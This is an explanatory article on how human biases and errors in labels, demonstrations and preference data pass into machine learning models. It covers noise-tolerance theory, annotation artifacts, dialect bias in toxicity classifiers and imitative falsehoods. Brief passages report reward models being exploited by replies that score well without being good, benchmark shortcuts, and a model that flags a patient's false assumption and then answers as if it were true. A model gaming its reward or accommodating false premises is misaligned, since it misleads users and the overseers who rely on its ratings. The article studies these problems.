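# Human biases in training data, and whether AI systems can surpass the people who supply it

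## What do people supply to a learning system, and what would count as surpassing them?

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. People made most of those examples. A spam filter learns from emails that users marked as junk, and a chatbot learns from a large part of the public web, then from sample answers and opinions about answers. People make mistakes, and those mistakes end up in the data. This raises two questions. How do errors pass from the people who produced the data (the *source*, whether one person or a crowd) into the trained system, and when does training shrink or magnify them? And can a system become better at a task than the people who taught it?

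### Four kinds of human data

By volume, nearly all of what people supply is plain writing, such as a recipe on a cooking site or a forum post about a broken dishwasher. A language model's training starts with *pretraining* on this writing, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one). The result is a *base model*. Olmo 3 is a useful example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, much of it from web crawls and academic PDFs, and then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge.

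A base model continues text, whether or not that answers a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which correctly completed a sentence about who was US president in 2006 and then continued with executive orders, a plant-breeding treaty and facts about the calendar. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that such a model also tends to reproduce the harmful or biased speech in its training text.

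A *label* is a person's answer attached to an example. Someone who presses "report spam" has labelled an email. Developers mostly use labels to train smaller classifiers, which filter a chatbot's pretraining text or screen its output, and to grade the finished chatbot. They seldom use labels to train the chatbot itself. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, contractors marked each output yes or no on points such as whether it gave harmful advice.

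A *demonstration* is a record of a person doing a task, such as a film of a cook making an omelette, that a system learns to imitate. For a language model, a demonstration is usually a well-written reply to a request. Training on such replies, called *supervised fine-tuning*, turns the base model into one that answers requests. InstructGPT's demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts.

In a *preference comparison*, a person picks the better of two outputs. In *Lecture 8*, for example, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Developers use comparisons partly because nobody can look up the correct answer to such a question, and partly because people can usually tell which of two poems is better even if they can't write a good one. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies at a time, over roughly 33,000 prompts.

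Much of this later material no longer comes straight from people. Modern systems often train on millions of demonstrations that mix human and machine-written text (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe for these stages, used 2.1 million demonstrations and 150,000 preference pairs. Machines also produced many of the preferences. In one batch of Olmo 3 pairs, a large model wrote every preferred reply and a much smaller model wrote every rejected one, while GPT-4.1 judged a separate batch, of 125,000 pairs (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). A last stage of Olmo 3's training replaces opinions with *verifiable rewards*, which are automatic checks such as unit tests. Human judgement still reaches the model indirectly, since the models that write and judge the pairs learned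 from human text and, in most cases, from human ratings.

### The training objectives

Writing, labels and demonstrations all go through the same formula, the *cross-entropy loss*. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters, θ, to make this number small:

loss(θ) = − average of log p_θ(y | x)

Here x is what the model receives and y is what the person produced, such as the next token of a forum post, the label on an email, or each successive token of a demonstrated reply. The term p_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gave to y beforehand. Fine-tuning on demonstrations keeps the pretraining loss, as Lambert notes, but changes the data and the masking. Masking leaves the request's tokens out of the average loss, so the model learns to write replies but not requests.

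The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose 70 of 100 raters call a comment toxic. A model that gives "toxic" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 (with natural logarithms), compared with 0.76 at 0.9 and 0.69 at 0.5. Now suppose the comment was a quotation that the 70 raters misread. The loss is still lowest at 0.7, because the formula includes what people said but has no term for what was true.

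Comparisons need another objective, since a choice between A and B supplies no text to copy. The standard one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each output a hidden score r and treats people's choices as noisy readings of the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises this to 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. To apply the formula, developers convert a language model into a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number r. They then train it to minimise −log P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply) over all their comparisons. The single number combines accuracy, tone, length, taste and whatever else influenced the raters. If most raters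 favour long answers, long answers get a higher r, and the model cannot record that the raters were wrong to favour them.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The fine-tuned language model writes replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The cycle repeats over many prompts. The quantity to maximise is

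average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the language model in training and π_ref is the same model before RLHF began. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the output probabilities of the two have moved apart, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because r is only an estimate of what people would say, and hard optimisation tends to turn up replies that score well without being good. No person rates anything at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the earlier rankings had to supply, through the reward model, a score for every new reply. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the comparisons directly, from the same kind of preference data.

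### Random and systematic error

A person who weighs 70 kilos steps on two bathroom scales many times. One scale jitters, showing 69.1, then 71.2, then 70.3. The other always reads two kilos high. A hundred readings from the first scale average out very close to 70, but any number of readings from the second average 72.

If b is the constant offset of a scale and σ is the typical size of its jitter, the expected squared error after averaging n independent readings is b² + σ²/n. When σ is one kilo, averaging a hundred readings reduces the jitter to about 0.1 kilo but leaves b unchanged.

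In human data, a *random error* is a mistake that varies from person to person or occasion to occasion, so it cancels out across many judgements. A *systematic error*, or bias, is a mistake that many people make in the same direction in the same kind of case, so collecting more data does not cancel it.

Real ratings contain both, and it is hard to tell from agreement figures how much there is of each. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with the method, reports that its own researchers agreed about 60% of the time on comparisons among four outputs, where chance would give 25%. Even people who shared an understanding of the task produced a good deal of noise. The researchers agreed with the hired labellers even less often, 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on a sentiment task.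 The labellers may have been noisier, or they may have been judging consistently by some other criterion.

Ouyang and colleagues ran a more informative check by hiring a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original 40 labellers, so the model had learned more than the original group's quirks. But both groups came from the same vendors, and the test could not have caught an error they shared.

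It is also somewhat unclear what counts as an error in a preference. InstructGPT's labellers were not the users who wrote the prompts, so a labeller who misunderstood what a user wanted made an ordinary mistake, but one who simply preferred one of two poems about a goldfish did not. Ratings can be called biased only if there is something for them to be wrong about, such as a fact, the user's intention, or the verdict the same rater would reach with more time.

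### Four standards

Saying that a system has surpassed the people who supplied its data can mean that it beats the typical contributor, the best contributor, or the contributors' pooled judgement, such as their average or majority vote. It can also mean that the system performs as well as it would have if trained on error-free data.

These differ even in simple cases. Suppose five people estimate the weights of parcels, and a model trains on their estimates. Each person makes the same error every time, and the five errors are −5, −3, +5, +6 and +7 kilos. The median error is 5 kilos in size, and the best estimator is off by 3. Averaging the five estimates leaves an error of +2, which is the part the group has in common. Suppose also that a model trained on the true weights would make no error.

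| Standard | Error to beat or match | Model off by 4 kg | Model off by 2.5 kg | Model off by 1 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the typical contributor | 5 kg | yes | yes | yes |
| Beat the best contributor | 3 kg | no | yes | yes |
| Beat the pooled judgement | 2 kg | no | no | yes |
| Match error-free data | 0 kg | no | no | no |

A model that learned the average of the five estimates would be more accurate than any of its teachers, but it would still overstate every parcel's weight by 2 kilos.

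The order of the rows depends on the numbers. If the five errors were +0.5, +5, +6, +6.5 and +7, the average would be off by 5 kilos, and a model off by 4 would be more accurate than the pool but much less accurate than the best individual, who is off by 0.5. A crude learner can also do poorly with error-free data. A model that can use only a parcel's size might be off by 4 kilos even after training on true weights, which would make it less accurate than the person in the original group who is off by 3. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove more generally that, for learners whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, none of the following implies another: beating the pooled labels, beating the best single supervisor, and matching a student trained on clean labels.

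Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than all the players in the data. This compares the model with the best individual contributor. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, also make a comparison with individuals when they describe language models with capabilities "beyond the scope of any one person". Neither statement means that a model surpassed its contributors' combined knowledge.

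### Judging work that people cannot check

In chess, the rules determine who won. For advice, essays and much research, people have to judge success, and they often come from the same pool as the people whose opinions trained the system. For example, InstructGPT's headline result is that labellers preferred its largest model's outputs to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people". *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls evaluating a model with the same humans who trained it "perilous". A good score shows that training has fitted the ratings, but not that the ratings capture what anyone cares about, and training rewards the model for exploiting peculiarities of the labelling process.

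Both questions matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Alignment by human feedback relies on people both to supply the training signal and to check the result, and they do both less reliably as the work gets harder to judge. A rater who cannot follow a long proof or a large program has to judge it by how it looks. If other raters rely on the same appearances, adding more of them makes the ratings more consistent but not more accurate. This problem remains even if a system can surpass its raters, because they will sometimes mark down a correct answer that looks wrong to them, and further training on those ratings will push the system back towards their mistake.

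## Which errors in human labels cancel out, and which does a model learn?

Suppose a company pays people to label photographs of mushrooms "edible" or "poisonous". On 90% of the photographs, each annotator is right 70% of the time, and annotators make their errors independently. The remaining 10% show a poisonous species that looks like a supermarket mushroom. Most people wrongly believe it is safe, so each annotator has an 80% chance of labelling it edible. Each annotator's overall accuracy is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20%, or 65%.

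The company then collects several labels per photograph and keeps the commonest one.

| Labels per photograph | Correct on ordinary photographs | Correct on the lookalike | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 65% |
| 3 | 78% | 10% | 72% |
| 5 | 84% | 6% | 76% |
| 11 | 92% | 1% | 83% |
| 101 | 100% | 0% | 90% |

A model that learns the most common label scores 90% and beats every annotator by 25 points. But it is also more uniformly biased than any of them, because it mislabels every photograph of the lookalike, whereas an annotator gets one in five right.

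The 90% depends on the mix of photographs. If the lookalike made up half of what users sent in, the model would score 50% and the annotators 45%, so it would lose most of its advantage.

Annotators agree more on the lookalike, which most of them mislabel, than on ordinary photographs. The most common answer gets about 80% of the votes on the lookalike and 70% on ordinary photographs. A company that removed every photograph with less than 75% agreement, as a quality check, would discard mostly good labels and keep mostly bad ones. Methods that estimate each annotator's reliability from agreement with colleagues have a similar weakness, because they give lower ratings to people who recognise the lookalike.

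### What random error costs

Many datasets have only one label per item, so there is no majority vote to take. A learner can still pool labels across items, because a rule that covers many similar items has to fit all of their labels at once. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how much data this takes. In their model, a teacher gives yes-or-no answers, and each answer is independently flipped with the same probability η (eta), which is below one half. The learner has a finite list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels.

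Take a rule that is wrong on a fraction d of the inputs. It disagrees with a label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, which happens at a rate of d(1 − η), or when the rule is right and the label has flipped, at a rate of (1 − d)η. The two add up to

η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with the labels at rate η, so the faulty rule disagrees more often by d(1 − 2η). The number of examples needed to tell two rates apart is proportional to one over the square of the gap between them when the gap is small, so the data needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Compared with clean labels, a model needs about 1.6 times as much data when 10% of labels flip, 6 times at 30%, and 100 times at 45%. At 50% the labels contain no information, so no amount of data helps.

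The number of examples needed also grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, and the learner doesn't have to know η beforehand, since the disagreement rate of the best rule is an estimate of it. But the result covers only how many examples are needed, not how long the computation takes. Angluin and Laird also proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for a very simple class of rules, so no known method is fast in every case.

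All of this assumes that η is the same for every input. Angluin and Laird give a counterexample with two inputs, where the right answer to both is yes. The first makes up 10% of the examples and its label is wrong 60% of the time. The second makes up 90% and its label is wrong 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels overall, so the average error rate is still below half. But a rule that answers no to the first input and yes to the second disagrees with only 47.2%. The learner therefore settles on the wrong rule, and more data makes this more certain.

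The mushroom labels have the same structure with a much lower average error rate. The correct rule disagrees with 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80% = 35% of the individual labels. A rule that is right about everything except the lookalike, which it classifies as edible, disagrees with only 29%. So even when the average error rate is well below one half, a learner can pick up an error if wrong labels outnumber right ones within some kind of input that it can tell apart from the rest.

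If an adversary picks the errors, the tolerable rate drops much further. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li that, for a wide class of problems, no learner can reliably get its error rate below the fraction of examples the adversary corrupts. A learner that needs to be 95% accurate could then tolerate less than 5% bad examples, compared with almost 50% if the errors were random. Human misconceptions fall in between, because they aren't chosen to do damage but do concentrate on particular inputs, unlike random errors.

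Rolnick, Veit and colleagues showed in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) that neural networks tolerate random error about as well as the theory suggests. They took MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. At that ratio, a picture of a three has the label "3" about 10.9% of the time and each of the other nine labels 9.9%. A convolutional network (a type designed for images) trained on this data still classified 91% of test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a deeper network reached 85% with ten random labels for each correct one.

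Learning from noisier labels again took more data. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. That is slightly faster than the proportional growth that Angluin and Laird's formula gives for the two-class case. Training averages the parameter changes from a batch of examples, and Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the changes due to random labels roughly cancel within a batch, while those due to correct labels add up. Consistent with this, larger batches made their networks more robust.

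They also tried structured noise, with 20 bad labels for every good one. They favoured particular wrong digits, such as the ones a network most easily confuses with the true digit, instead of spreading the bad labels evenly. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label became about as frequent as the correct one, then fell.

This experiment shows that lopsided errors cancel out as long as they stay in the minority. People sometimes take it as evidence that biased human labels would do little harm, but it doesn't support that conclusion. The wrong label never became more common than the right one, as it does in the mushroom misconception. The chance of a wrong label also depended only on which digit the picture showed, so a badly written seven that most people read as a one was no more likely to be labeled "1" than a clear seven.

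### Habits and beliefs in real labels

Some of the clearest evidence on whether real annotators make mostly harmless or mostly shared errors comes from natural language inference. In this task, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second is definitely true, possibly true, or definitely false given the first. To build the datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a first sentence and asked them to write one sentence for each of these three cases.

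Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. The task should be impossible without the first sentence, and always guessing the most common answer scores about 34%. The classifier scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI.

It could do this because workers in a hurry use the same shortcuts. They write false sentences by adding "nobody" or "never", or by saying that someone is sleeping, which contradicts nearly any activity. They write true ones by replacing "dog" with "animal", and ones that might be true by inventing a purpose, so those sentences tend to be longer. Some of the shortcuts may come from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines included "There are animals outdoors" as a true sentence for "Two dogs are running through a field", and both "animal"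 and "outdoors" are among the words that most strongly indicate a true sentence in the dataset.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test questions into an easy set, which the one-sentence classifier got right, and a hard set, which it got wrong. They tested three of the best systems of the time on both. The strongest scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. This gap didn't show in its overall score of 86.5%, because the same crowd had written the training and test questions.

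These labels are all correct. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" does contradict the statement that she is selling them. But the workers shared a habit, which left a pattern that a model could use instead of working out what the sentences mean. The pattern is also hard to remove afterwards. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no" leaves "no" mostly in the other two classes, where it becomes a new clue.

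Getting rid of such clues can make the questions too hard even for a model that sees both sentences. For a later dataset, *Adversarial NLI* (2019), writers looked for examples that current models got wrong. In the last two of its three rounds, a model trained on the new data scored about 42% when it saw only the second sentence, and a model that saw both scored only about 43%. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeats the one-sentence test on three datasets written by language models and finds clues there too. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did much better on sentences from other language models than on the human-written ones in SNLI, which suggests that the language models write in similar ways.

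A habit can also belong to one person. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets in which a few people had written most of the examples. In one of them, a set of science questions called OpenBookQA, one person had written 24%. A language model fine-tuned to recognise the most productive writers from the text alone identified that person with an F1 score of 0.8 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Adding the writer's ID to each question raised accuracy in answering the questions from 52.2% to 56.4%, although the ID contains no information about science.

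The more revealing test was to train a model on examples from some writers and test it on examples from others. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by between 12 and 23 points for all five groups of held-out writers. To check whether those writers had simply asked harder questions, Geva and colleagues took the most productive writers, held each one out in turn, and moved 10% to 30% of that person's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points, which would not happen if the questions were just hard. Accuracy rose in the same way on a set of commonsense questions. On MultiNLI, with 380 writers and over 400,000 examples, the effect was marginal.

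The contrast with MultiNLI suggests that whether an error is random or systematic depends partly on how a developer collects the data. One person's favorite phrasing is noise if they wrote a thousandth of the dataset, but a pattern worth learning if they wrote a quarter of it. Recruiting more writers turns individual habits back into noise, but doesn't remove the habits that all the writers share.

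Shared errors in toxicity labels harm speakers of African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans. Some everyday AAE words sound rude to outsiders. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which means "I saw him yesterday" in AAE. Perspective, a commercial toxicity detector, gave the AAE version a toxicity score of 95% and the other version 6%.

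Sap and colleagues used a word-based tool to estimate the dialect of tweets in two widely used datasets labelled by crowd workers. African American English (AAE) had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other. The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset. The classifier trained on the first flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive, against 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. Checking accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem, because accuracy was higher on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). These figures are possible only if annotators had called nearly nine in ten of the AAE tweets offensive, so a classifier could score well by flagging almost all of them.

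Part of that imbalance may come from how researchers chose the tweets, since they started the first dataset by searching for terms from a hate speech database. But the imbalance is unlikely to be limited to one dataset. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found systematic racial bias in all of them.

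These labels may not be errors, since people are entitled to find a word offensive. In a second experiment, Sap and colleagues asked separate groups of workers to rate 1,351 tweets, and told some groups the tweet's likely dialect or suggested that they consider the author's likely race. The average rating of AAE tweets as offensive to anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some workers may only have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. But if the lower ratings were sincere, many of the original labels were mistakes by the workers' own standards, and workers shared these mistakes because the labelling task had left out the same information for everyone.

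Recruiting more Black annotators may not fix biased labels on posts in African American English (AAE). *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts, then 173 people rate 571 posts, with six ratings per post. White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE posts. Annotators' beliefs mattered more than their race, and mattered most for posts that were actually anti-Black. The higher people scored on a questionnaire about racist beliefs, the less racist they rated those posts, with a correlation of −0.57. People with higher scores also rated AAE posts as very slightly more racist, with a correlation of 0.09.

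In a pilot check, Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated somewhat more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If it holds up, a detector can end up closer to one group's opinions without anyone intending it. A vote among annotators cannot determine whose opinion should count, and its result depends on whom the company hired.

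Most of this work concerns raters' stable traits, such as beliefs or dialect. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that working conditions matter too. For example, raters who spend months on distressing material under time pressure might all drift towards preferring more emotionally validating replies. The paper contains predictions and a plan for testing them, but no data yet.

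A drift that all raters share would be a systematic error, so averaging would not remove it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also point out that if raters' errors rise and fall together, extra raters add less information than independent ones would. By the standard formula, n raters whose errors have a correlation of ρ give as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred raters are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and a million are equivalent to about ten.

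### Accurate records of the wrong thing

A dataset can mislead even when every entry in it is correct. American health systems use commercial software to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used program and found that, at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The program predicted the cost of a patient's care and treated cost as a measure of need. But Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally sick white patients.

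Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees specialists at a cost of $10,000 a year while the other can't get appointments and costs $6,000. Both bills are accurate, but a model that uses predicted cost to measure need will rank the second patient as less in need, even if it predicts both bills perfectly. More data would improve the cost predictions without correcting this error. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, removing the racial disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

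In the mushroom example, the misconception now lies with whoever decided what the annotators should record, rather than with the annotators themselves. That can make it harder to spot, because an audit of the labels would find no errors.

In a study of knee pain, Pierson and colleagues (2021) tried changing the label as a remedy. Radiologists grade the severity of arthritis from X-rays. Among patients with the same grade, Black patients report more pain on average. The extra pain comes either from something outside the knee or from something inside it that the grading system doesn't measure.

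The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes how Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people to predict from each X-ray how much pain the patient had reported, then tested it on another 1,295 people. The network's only input was the X-ray, so any difference it found had to be visible there. Its severity score accounted for much of the racial gap in pain that the radiologists' grades had left unexplained. The X-rays therefore contained some evidence that the radiologists had overlooked, and a system trained to copy their grades would have learned to overlook it too. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a philosophical paper that uses the study as its main example, presents this as a new use for machine learning, in which the algorithm's purpose is to remedy a disparity.

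Patients' reports also contain errors. People differ in how readily they complain, and if whole groups differ in this, the new label has a systematic error too. It was useful because its errors had a different origin from the radiologists', so comparing the reports with the radiologists' grades could show where the grades fell short.

### When a classifier exaggerates its data

The mushroom model amplified the error in its labels. Annotators called the lookalike edible 80% of the time, and the model did so every time. The extra 20 points came from the last step, when the model turned a probability into an answer.

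Before the model picks an answer, its probabilities match the labels: 0.8 for "edible" on a lookalike and 0.7 for the correct answer on an ordinary photograph. If it picked answers at random in those proportions, it would score 65%, the same as an annotator. If it always picks the most likely answer, it scores 90%, because it no longer makes the random errors but makes the shared error on every lookalike. Sampling from a language model at low temperature has a similar effect.

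A model can also amplify correlations between groups and activities in the same way. Suppose a classifier has to label the people in a set of kitchen photographs as men or women, and 67% of them are women. In 70% of the photographs, the classifier can see which label is right. In the other 30%, the person is turned away or out of focus, so it can rely only on the kitchen and chooses "woman" every time because that is the likelier answer. It will label 0.7 × 67% + 0.3 × 100%, or about 77%, of the people as women. Zhao and colleagues (2017) demonstrated an effect of this kind in image classifiers. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary, the classifiers amplified the links between gender and activity beyond their rates in the training data.

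The toxicity classifier that flagged 46.3% of harmless AAE tweets also fits the pattern. The annotators had not called those tweets offensive. But when a tweet's wording is ambiguous and most similar tweets in the data are labeled "offensive", a classifier that picks the most likely label will flag it.

This mechanism would cause no amplification if every photograph made the answer plain, because the classifier would have no doubtful cases to push to one side. A classifier that reports its probabilities, or samples from them, would also match the data's totals on average if its probabilities were accurate, though it would make more individual mistakes. If the kitchen photographs showed equal numbers of men and women, the kitchen would favour neither answer.

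Picking the most likely answer explains only part of the effect. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary, Wang and Russakovsky found that the direction of the effect depends partly on whether the group or the activity is easier to recognise. Subramonian and colleagues proved that a ridge regression model with very many parameters can amplify group differences even when the classes are balanced. Ridge regression outputs a number, so it never has to choose between answers.

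Hall and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of how classifiers exaggerate biases in their training data. They found that the effect varied with model capacity, training length and training set size, and that more data did not steadily reduce it. Developers therefore have to measure it in their own classifiers, by comparing each group's share of the model's answers with its share of the labels.

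## What do models absorb from human writing and behaviour?

The mushroom classifier learned a misconception because most annotators had entered it as a label. A base model can learn one in the same way from ordinary sentences. Suppose 80 of every 100 web sentences beginning "If you smash a mirror, you will have" continue with "seven years of bad luck", and the other 20 continue with something about broken glass. Pretraining moves the model's probabilities towards 0.8 and 0.2, and at a temperature near zero the model completes the sentence with "seven years of bad luck" every time.

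The people who wrote those 80 sentences did not necessarily believe the superstition. Some were writing fiction or articles about folklore, and hardly anyone bothers to write that smashing a mirror has no effect on luck. A model can therefore pick up a falsehood that most of the people who wrote its training data would reject if asked.

### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if the model's training text makes it likely. The paper contrasts this with GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). GPT-3 made that error because it had not learned multiplication well enough, not because anything people had written made 14,812 likely.

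Errors of the second kind would occur even if everything on the web were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining on error-free text still leads to false statements, particularly about facts with no pattern to learn. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

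A larger model fits its training text more closely, so it should make fewer mistakes on tasks like multiplication and more mistakes that imitate false claims in the text. To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model they tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human.

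The truthfulness score counted "No comment" as truthful, so a model that never answered would have scored 100%. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the human's. The human was one person with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question, so the human's 94% measures what a careful person can look up rather than what people typically believe.

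Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The small models did better partly because their answers contained less information.

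The evidence suggests that larger models did worse mainly because of the misconceptions, rather than the phrasing of the questions. Lin and colleagues had tried more than half of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which biases the test against that model. But GPT-Neo/J, which wasn't used in the filtering, also did worse at larger sizes. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Rewording the original questions made little difference.

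The trend with size has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update to the benchmark, reports that the most capable models now often score highest. On a new version with two answer choices per question, it reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, was probably close to human level. Even base models now seem to improve with size, but they still score well below chat models of similar general ability. The update attributes this gap to later training, such as RLHF, that targets truthfulness. Kalai and colleagues also cite work in which RLHF and related methods reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' output.

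Human ratings can remove errors that came from human writing, probably because the web contains corrections as well as myths, and a base model learns to continue both kinds of text. In the 2021 tests, changing only the prompt made a large difference to how truthful GPT-3 was. If this is right, later training only has to make the kind of text that corrects myths the default, and doesn't have to teach the model that mirrors have no effect on luck. Larger base models may also be better at telling a factual question from the opening of a folk tale. Neither mechanism would remove a misconception that nobody has corrected in writing, because the false answer would be the most likely one after any prompt.

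The multiple-choice scores are unreliable, so it is hard to say how much models have improved. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The two-answer version was meant to fix this, but *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that a classifier using six surface features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations, still picks out true answers 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. One reason, according to the paper's project page, is that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is natural in a test about myths, where the right answer is often "No".

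This doesn't prove that models take the shortcut. According to the 2025 update, nearly all models did better with two answers than with the original longer list, even though the longer list should have given them more clues. But some models may have seen the questions in training. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) flags gemma-7b as contaminated with TruthfulQA. Open-ended answers would avoid the clues, but *HalluLens* (2025) notes that the model originally used to grade them is now deprecated.

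Newer tests suggest that current models know most common misconceptions but do not always act on that knowledge. *MRI-Eval* (2026) includes ten questions about misconceptions in magnetic resonance imaging. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all ten correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all missed the same one. A shared error in their training text could explain this, but ten questions are too few to establish much.

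*MedRedFlag* (2026) uses real health questions that rest on a false assumption. GPT-5 scored 88% on addressing the assumption, but also 73% on accommodating it. Claude Opus 4.5, as a second judge, gave nearly the same scores. GPT-5 seems to have often pointed out the mistake and then answered the question as if the patient had been right.

### Which stage of training does a bias come from?

A bias in a finished chatbot's answers could come from pretraining, demonstrations or preference data, and looking at the answers alone won't show which.

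Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of demonstrations, Tulu-2 and Flan, repeating each combination with three random seeds. If the demonstrations cause the biases, models fine-tuned on the same set should have similar biases even when their base models differ. If the base model causes them, models with the same base should have similar biases whichever demonstrations they were fine-tuned on.

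The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases in each model by giving it pairs of prompts and comparing its answers. To test anchoring, for example, they asked in one prompt what percentage to allocate to some purpose, and in the other they first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two prompts, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A positive score means the model is biased in the same direction as people typically are.

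Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same demonstrations. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. Grouping models by base gave 0.104, grouping them by demonstrations gave 0.028, and random groups averaged 0.014. Even the groups that shared a base overlapped heavily. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

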